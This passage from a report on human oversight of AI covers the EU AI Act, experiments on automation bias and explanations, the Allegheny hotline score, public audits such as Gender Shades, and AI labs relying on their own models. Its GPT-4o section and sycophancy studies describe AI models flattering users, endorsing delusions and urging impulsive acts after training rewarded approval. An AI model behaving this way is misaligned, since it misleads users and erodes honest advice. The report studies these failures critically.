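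Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These systems include tools for hiring, credit scoring and decisions on welfare benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, detect anomalies, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For AI that identifies people from a distance, two such overseers must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

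An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

The overseer described in Article 14 would meet several of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. But the article sets no minimum number of errors the overseer must catch. An organisation could train its reviewers, give them a stop button and warn them about automation bias without finding out whether they catch any errors.

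### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Of these, 23 are laws or bills, 8 are official guidance, and 10 are about American risk scores for criminal justice and child welfare. He defines oversight as a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

| Approach | Documents | Example | Objection |
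|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | An agency can add a token human and carry on |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Judges may depart from a defendant's risk score | People often overrule algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines the term, and its usual ingredients seldom improve decisions |

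He included the American risk scores because they were controversial, so the counts are not a guide to how common each approach is worldwide.

His main criticism is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges regularly overrule risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores favored release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Reviewers can also be expected to struggle because agencies tend to adopt an algorithm when it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

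The other criticism is that a reviewer who cannot do the job makes a bad system easier to adopt and takes the blame when it fails. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and disciplined the officers, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

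This second criticism mostly depends on the first, since feeling safer would be reasonable if reviewers caught most errors. Much of the evidence he had in 2021 came from earlier kinds of software and from laboratory tasks. More recent experiments have used professionals, larger samples and language models.

### Professionals who knew that the AI would discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested roughly the kind of reviewer that EU law describes. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany play job applicants and borrowers. As applicants, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes. As borrowers, they received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

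The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one. Those with advice could see how much weight the model gave each characteristic. The researchers also warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

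This warning did not change how often people followed the advice. Reviewers with the generic model were as likely to follow its advice as reviewers with the fair model. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither sex, and those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model did not remove the preference for German applicants.

Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so automation bias was not the cause. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice. Most reviewers would have earned more money by always following the model.

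A regulator who checked how often reviewers disagreed with the system would therefore have judged them independent, even though the system's bias still affected whom they chose. Even a small influence adds up over many decisions. Suppose advice raises the chance that a reviewer picks the man from 50% to 55%. Over 12 choices, this changes about 0.6 outcomes on average, which no reviewer would notice in their own record. Over 100,000 choices, it moves about 5,000 jobs from women to men.

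These reviewers knew about the flaw and had the power to correct for it, but the experiment gave them little reason to. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the discriminatory models were more accurate, at about 91% or 92% compared with 84.5%. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants described themselves as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The reviewers lacked one of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, fitting intentions. Participants also asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI and complained that they never learned how their choices had turned out.

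The stakes were a few euros and the applicants' task was artificial, so a real personnel department that feared a lawsuit might behave better. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) still concluded from the results that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### When a written explanation helps

Reviewers who need to understand a system could ask it to explain its recommendations. A language model can easily write a fluent reason for anything it recommends, but that reason may not describe how it reached the recommendation.

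*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School and elsewhere. In it, 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 community screeners) assessed 48 real entries to a global health competition and decided which should go on to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some saw such a recommendation with a written rationale.

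Evaluators with AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Adding a rationale to the advice made no significant difference on factual criteria, but on criteria that required personal judgment, evaluators followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts. Judging by their mouse movements, evaluators who engaged more with a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to overrule it, though it is unclear whether closer reading caused their scepticism or resulted from it.

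More deference would be welcome if the advice were better than the evaluators' own judgment. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), both groups with AI advice made better decisions than people working alone, across 3,002 decisions in all. Rationales increased compliance but did not improve decision quality. Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that, in the newest version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Evaluators given rationales relied on the persuasive text instead of checking, and so rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

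*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite, using questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants got an AI's answer either alone or with a language model's explanation, an expert's explanation, or a set of probabilities.

| Support | Accepted correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
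| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI-written explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

The two experiments probably had different results because of what readers could check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can compare an explanation with the passage and find the faulty step. An evaluator who reads that a health project "lacks a credible path to scale" has nothing comparable to check the claim against. If that is right, explanations help least with the goals that are hardest to measure, where institutions are most likely to have chosen a poor proxy.

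Explanations can also draw attention to the wrong evidence of bias. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues had an AI system read biographies and guess whether each person was a teacher or a professor, and showed people the words that had influenced it. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that participants overruled the system 4.5 points more often when the explanation highlighted words related to gender, but their decisions were no better or fairer. A biased system that relies on words with no obvious link to gender would not prompt these extra overrides.

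*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a better outcome in simulated parole decisions when the explanations addressed fairness directly. The researchers invented the recommendations and explanations because they could not be sure of finding every bias in a real model and wanted to control the size and direction of the bias. An agency would have to find out how its own system was biased before it could give its reviewers similar explanations, and reviewers who see only single cases could not find this out.

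### A hotline whose staff corrected a faulty score

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a technical accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20, which combined predictions of whether the county would place a child outside the home and whether somebody would report the child again. If the predicted risk of placement reached 18, the screen displayed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

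For some time, a software fault fed wrong data into the score, often by returning zeros for a family's history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated what the scores should have been for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores that workers saw. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

Workers took the tool into account. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the reports that deserved the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they followed the tool less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

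The workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports, compared with 15% of the others, so the workers had chosen well. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, workers were as likely to investigate a high-risk report as if the label had been displayed.

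These workers had several advantages over the other reviewers described above. They had heard the call or been told what was said, information the tool did not have. They could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history when the score did not reflect it, and they had time to read them. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so they knew how to judge a call without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after 2016 would do as well.

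The tool showed workers only a score, without an explanation or the data behind it, and this may also have helped. If it had shown these, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records. The Harvard results make the second possibility more plausible than it would have seemed in 2020.

This evidence, however, concerns a malfunction rather than a flawed objective. A correct score existed, and the data needed to calculate it were in the county's database. Suppose the county had been wrong to predict placements and repeat reports, perhaps because neighbours report poor families more readily than rich ones. The database would then have had the same bias as the score, and workers who consulted it would have found support for the tool's mistake. The study's main measure of workers' performance is how close they came to the score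 the tool was designed to produce, so it cannot test whether they would have noticed that the design was wrong.

### How long those advantages will last

Other research supports the idea that reviewers do well when they bring their own knowledge to the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine hired online workers for tasks they had no stake in and knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found none used experts on tasks from their own jobs, and three more such studies found only weak evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that its strength varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

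How people learn from the AI may also matter. An earlier meta-analysis had found that people working with AI do not on average outperform the better of the two working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies in that meta-analysis and argues that its conclusion was too pessimistic, because most of the experiments neglected the conditions under which people learn. This fits the complaint of the Italian and German professionals that nobody told them how their choices had turned out. An hour-long experiment also gives people much less chance to learn than ten years in a job. However, people learn to recognise a system's mistakes on the job only if those mistakes eventually come to light, and unmeasured flaws mostly stay hidden.

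Even among experts, agreement rates can hide whether people rely on an AI appropriately. A doctor who had already reached the right diagnosis and a doctor who abandoned it for the AI's wrong one both count as agreeing with the AI. Campagner et al. (2026) developed measures of AI's influence and applied them to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time, but how appropriately they relied on it varied.

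One reason to expect reviewers' advantages to shrink is that AI systems increasingly have the same information as their reviewers. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) re-examined data from earlier, optimistic work on simple ways of checking AI answers. It found that the good results probably came partly from human evaluators having knowledge the models lacked, and that this advantage diminishes as models improve. A present-day system could process the hotline call and the whole family history, leaving the worker without a separate source of evidence.

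The other reason is that it is hard to keep reviewers alert when errors are rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more it costs to motivate people to oversee it. This resembles Athey and colleagues' point about workers who fall asleep at the wheel. Suppose it takes ten minutes to check a case properly. If one case in ten is wrong, a perfect reviewer finds an error every 100 minutes on average. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the reviewer finds one about every 167 hours, or once a month when working full-time. Few people would stay alert for that long, especially if they are paid by the case and can earn more by rushing.

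Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can in this way keep nominal oversight while losing the ability to scrutinise what they approve. They recommend that reviewers write down the reasons for important decisions in their own words. Green mentions a similar measure, making people record a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. Both would preserve some independent judgment, but would take up much of the time the machine was meant to save.

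### Reviewing the objective

Even the hotline workers, despite their advantages, apparently did not discover the fault. They corrected many of its effects one report at a time, and each correction looked like an ordinary disagreement about one family. Someone had to compare displayed scores with recalculated ones across thousands of reports to see the pattern in the errors. A reviewer can judge a case correctly without learning anything about the system, so the same fault will still be there for the next worker.

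Some flaws do not appear in any single case, however well informed the reviewer is. Suppose a tool approves 50% of applicants from one group and 45% from an equally deserving second group. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 1,560 cases from each group. Even a conscientious reviewer who handles ten cases a day, half of them from each group, would have to keep a tally for 312 working days. An auditor who pooled the files of 100 such reviewers would have enough cases in just over three days.

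The Joint Research Centre's team makes a related distinction between "individual" oversight, in which a person can overrule particular decisions, and "systemic" oversight, in which someone makes sure beforehand that the AI is fair. The EU's AI Act contains some of each. Article 14 is mainly about people who watch a system in use, while other parts require developers to examine their training data for bias and manage foreseeable risks. These other duties come closer to examining the AI's objective, although much of the examining is done by the developer who chose that objective.

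Green wants to shift the emphasis from the individual reviewer to the institution. Under his proposal, an agency must first justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be prohibited, and the algorithm's role should be smaller the more a decision needs individual judgment or the less trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency must also show by experiment that its staff can oversee the system, testing first with laypeople in a laboratory and then with practitioners. It then publishes its report, which the public or an elected body must approve before the system is used. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after a public meeting and a council vote.

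The requirement to test reviewers is the strongest part of this proposal because it would measure whether they catch errors instead of assuming it. An agency could give its staff a hundred cases with known errors and count how many they catch, which Article 14 does not require. The test would cover only errors the agency has thought of. If the hospital had tested its doctors with wrongly calculated cost scores, they might have done well, and the hospital would have been more confident in a score that predicted the wrong thing.

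The final vote is weaker because the people who vote may know as little as the school board or the Australian Cabinet did. Green expects the agency to supply the evidence the council relies on, so in Aghion and Tirole's model the council is an uninformed principal whose agent has a stake in the decision.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes giving oversight of agencies' AI systems to auditors and courts. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", and judges could not examine every resulting decision. Each agency would keep a dossier on the purpose, testing, monitoring and versions of each system, and would have to go through a new legal process for any update that amounted to changing the rule the system applies. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards of quality,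 fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

This would make pooled comparisons routine, which individual review never does. But whether it catches flaws depends largely on who sets the standards. The hospital's cost score met its industry's standard, so a court that deferred to an audit against that standard would have let the flaw stand. The auditor would have found the flaw only if someone had suggested a different comparison.

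Publishing the report may therefore do more good than voting on it. A council member who reads that the canteen system will pursue price, punctuality and safety has no particular reason to object, but a cook reading the same page could point out that nobody plans to check what food is thrown away.

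## How public complaint and competition correct AI products

People who use a commercial AI product have more leverage than a cook who finds a gap in a council's report, because they can complain in public and move to a rival. The cook has no vote and must hope that somebody listens. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a flawed version of ChatGPT within days of releasing it, although it had done well in the company's tests. This case supports the optimists more strongly than any other in this report.

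### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the updated model uncritically praised virtually any idea and supported delusions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

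The problem arose in reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

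Harmless changes can add up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If two teams each propose adding 20 points to the weight on approval, either change alone is safe because training still favours candour over flattery. Making both changes causes training to reward flattery.

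Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding, with generally good results. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered attempts to misuse the model. None of the pre-release tests tracked flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

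Some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said it "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on its good figures over this vague unease among its staff, and later called that "the wrong call". Its shorter first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

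The flattery was a flaw in the model's objective, because OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had trained and released a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. OpenAI had not measured the flaw when it released the update, and the flaw may have improved users' ratings.

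By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April, four days after the release began, it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By contrast, the Australian government took 35 months to stop Robodebt after newspapers reported on it.

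OpenAI had several advantages over the Australian officials. It could remove the flaw by restoring a working earlier version, even before it had found the cause. It lost little by admitting the mistake, and its users could open a rival chatbot in a minute. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that people caught flattery by comparing versions of ChatGPT and by checking its answers against those of other chatbots. If OpenAI had made the model slightly more flattering every week for a year, users would have had no sudden change to complain about.

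### Milder flattery in later models

After the rollback, OpenAI began to measure sycophancy, the researchers' term for excessive flattery and agreement. It scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model on a test where lower is better. In early tests with real traffic, flattering answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

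A model trained on such a score might learn to avoid only the flattery that the grader detects, so outside tests are important. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both models in the ordinary chat interface and confirmed that ChatGPT-5 flattered less and disagreed more, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

Other companies track the problem too. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 on a scale from 1 to 10 in Anthropic's own audit, and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60. Progress at Google was less steady. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Gemini 2.0 Flash an average sycophancy score of 1.43. The next generation was worse, with 1.71 for Flash and 1.94 for the larger Pro model. The best Gemini 3.0 model scored 1.42, about the same as 2.0 Flash.

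How much flattery researchers still find depends on what they count. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) counts how often a model reverses its stance. Among 17 models, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate, at 5.3% of topics, and a small open model from Mistral had the highest, at 55.7%. More capable models generally held their position better.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, looked for subtler forms of sycophancy. They took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. For posts where the forum had blamed the poster, they checked whether a model validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing of events. They also checked whether a model would side with each party to the same quarrel in turn. They tested each model both on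 the public website and through the interface for software developers.

| Model | Sycophantic on the public website | Sycophantic through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

These figures combine all four forms and include some ordinary politeness, since softened criticism is often kind. Still, a model that almost never abandoned its stance in one study was sycophantic more than half the time in the other.

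It is less clear how much harm this does. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. People who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted their chatbot more and rated its answers higher, by 9% according to the 2025 version of the paper.

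*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Its 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, yet participants who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they had consulted it than if they had not. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the opposite.

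The two findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared flattering advice with candid advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no advice. A chatbot's advice can favour the user and still include something the user had overlooked. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more flattering, the benefit of its advice shrank.

They also asked whether competition was making flattery worse. They put the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but there had been no significant trend since 2024. Participants liked the extra-flattering chatbot slightly less and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a difference that could be due to chance.

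In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), however, 54.6% of 500 people who had tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was the most useful. The two experiments suggest that users want roughly as much flattery as they already get. Competition then punishes a company whose chatbot flatters users far more than that, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, but gives the company little reason to make it flatter them less.

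### An audit that named three companies

Public complaint works less well when customers don't suffer from a flaw themselves. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on portraits of members of parliament, chosen to include many women and people with darker skin. All three products made few mistakes with lighter-skinned men and many with darker-skinned women.

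They needed no confidential data, unlike the team that audited the hospital risk score, because they could use the products as any paying developer could. They sent the companies the results in December 2017, without naming them in the paper, and made the names public the following February. Because they named three competitors together, any company that did nothing risked looking worse than the other two.

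Buolamwini and Raji (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between a product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
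| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

IBM released a new version 66 days after it received the results, and the other two companies took just over six months. All three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing, and made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men.

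The comparison does not prove that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, and the named companies may already have been planning new versions. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. The companies also had a commercial reason to act, because reducing mistakes with women's faces makes a product more accurate overall.

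If publicity caused the change, its effect was narrow. Amazon and Kairos sold the same kind of product and had access to the same press coverage, yet their results in 2018 were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. The industry also still had problems with face recognition after the named companies got better at guessing gender. A later US government study tested 189 algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

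A company can also dispute a bad result. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published a test of Amazon's face recognition, Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the required confidence level too low. According to POGO, an American group that monitors government, a spokesperson said that Amazon guided police customers to use at least 95%. The same day, Amazon recommended at least 99% in a blog post. A police department would have learned little from this exchange about whether the product was reliable.

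### Qualities that buyers can and cannot judge

Economists have a theory of which flaws competition corrects. In 1970 Philip Nelson distinguished *search* qualities, which a buyer can check before paying, from *experience* qualities, which a buyer learns about through use. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added *credence* qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after use, or can judge only at great expense. One of their examples is appendix removal. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so never learns whether the operation was necessary.

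The accuracy of AI transcription software is a search quality, meaning buyers can check it before they buy. A law firm can run recordings of ten old hearings through two products and compare the results with the official transcripts. If one makes 20 errors per 1,000 words and the other makes 60, the firm buys the first, and the second vendor must improve its product or cut its price.

A bakery that pays for AI sales forecasts is buying an experience quality, which it can judge only after using the product. Suppose the bakery used to throw away 8% of its bread, and after a month with the software it is throwing away 15%. It cancels the subscription, but it has already wasted a month's worth of extra bread. Competition corrects this flaw more slowly but still reliably, because each customer discovers it and can leave.

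An employer might use software to narrow 400 job applicants to a shortlist of 20. Suppose 40 of the applicants are excellent, and half of those have a career gap, often because they were raising children. One product picks 20 excellent candidates regardless of gaps, and another picks the 20 excellent candidates who have no gap.

| | First product | Second product |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent candidates on the shortlist | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
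| Chance of selection for an excellent candidate without a gap | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of selection for an excellent candidate with a gap | 50% | 0% |

The employer is satisfied with either product, because both give it 20 excellent people to interview. It may want to treat parents fairly, but it cannot judge the software's fairness even after using it (which makes fairness a credence quality), because it never meets the applicants the software rejected. Those applicants know only that they did not get an interview. If the second vendor saved money by not testing for bias against parents and charges less, the employer will buy the second product. Competition then makes the flaw more common, because it rewards vendors for saving money on qualities that buyers cannot check.

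This helps explain what happened to flattery. The April 2025 update praised almost anything, and people learned this by using it for a weekend. Milder flattery is closer to a credence quality, which people can't judge even after using the product. If a chatbot agrees that a quarrel was the other person's fault, the user may not apologise, and will never know how the friendship would have gone if they had.

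### What rivals, journalists and auditors need

Optimists can reply that buyers need not judge everything for themselves. Qualities fall into Darby and Karni's third category because they are expensive for the buyer to check, and somebody else may be willing to pay for the check. *Gender Shades* published an audit of this kind for face analysis. An auditor could do the same for the second screening product by sending it 1,000 pairs of invented applications, each pair identical except for a career gap, and publishing the results. Any employer could then look up the product's fairness before buying, which would make fairness a search quality.

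Suppose the test costs $50,000 and 500 employers each pay $3,000 a year for the product. If knowing the result is worth $2,000 to each employer, none will pay for the test alone, although it is worth $1 million to them together. An independent auditor would struggle to collect that money because employers can read a published result for free. But a competing vendor could win customers worth $1.5 million a year by exposing the product's flaws, so the test is cheap for that vendor. A journalist would also gain readers from the story, and an academic would gain a publication.

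A vendor has no incentive to expose a flaw in a rival's product if its own product has the same flaw. The makers of hospital risk scores had little reason to criticize each other for predicting cost, because the whole industry judged its products by how well they did so. Likewise, a chatbot company cannot easily advertise that a rival's chatbot leans towards its users when all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested do the same.

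Outsiders also need access to the product that the public uses. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 sycophancy studies tested models mainly through the developer interface. An auditor who tested ChatGPT this way would have found a sycophancy rate of 63.6%, while the rate on the public website was 81.6%. To test the websites, Klem and Peters had to write software that types prompts into them, which companies' defences against bots can interrupt. Buolamwini and Raji note that auditors may also breach a company's terms of service or an American law against computer misuse.

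Access has to continue because companies keep changing their products. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared GPT-5 results obtained through the developer interface in August and October 2025 and found that the model's behaviour had completely reversed. A buyer who relied on the August results in October would have been badly misinformed.

Independent testing matters because the choice of method can change the result. IBM repeated the *Gender Shades* method on its new product and announced an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Buolamwini and Raji measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the guesses in which its software was at least 99% confident. It disclosed this, but a customer who saw only the 3.5% figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved. Outside reviewers who depend on an AI company for their evidence are in a weaker position than Buolamwini and Raji, who could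 run the product themselves.

Finally, exposure leads to correction through the market only if customers can switch and want to. ChatGPT's users could switch easily. A hospital that has built its patient records around one company's software would need months, and an Australian with a false debt could not switch to another welfare agency. Often the person harmed is not the customer. Employers choose the screening software and police departments choose the face recognition, so a rejected applicant or a wrongly identified suspect cannot switch products. They depend on the buyer caring about the published result, or on a court or regulator that penalizes the buyer for ignoring it.

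## AI companies that rely on AI for their own code and research

An AI company that uses its own model to write software is both the vendor and the customer. It can change how the model is trained, which gives it far more control than a hospital that licenses a risk score, and it suffers directly if the model works badly. Its staff also understand these systems better than almost anyone else. If the right to overrule AI is enough to correct flawed objectives anywhere, it should be enough at these companies. But they are also the closest current example of people approving work that they increasingly cannot check.

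### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

Anthropic counted the lines merged into production that its records could attribute to Claude. It considers the result conservative because the records have gaps and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines. In October, the company reported a share of over 90% in the filing for its stock market listing, as covered in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) describes this figure as a share of code contributions, which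 may not be quite the same as a share of merged lines.

AI's share of research is harder to measure than its share of code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it partly reflects Claude's judgment of its own contribution.

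| Anthropic's figure | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | May 2026 | Counting lines attributable to Claude |
| Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions | September 2026 | Company figure in a securities filing |
| Engineers merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Counting lines |
| Researchers produced 4 times as much as they would without AI | March 2026 | Median guess in a poll of 130 staff |
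| Claude led 26% of AI research and development | August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. A company about to sell shares also has a reason to publish impressive numbers, and Nolan (2026) pointed out in Fortune that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it released the June figures.

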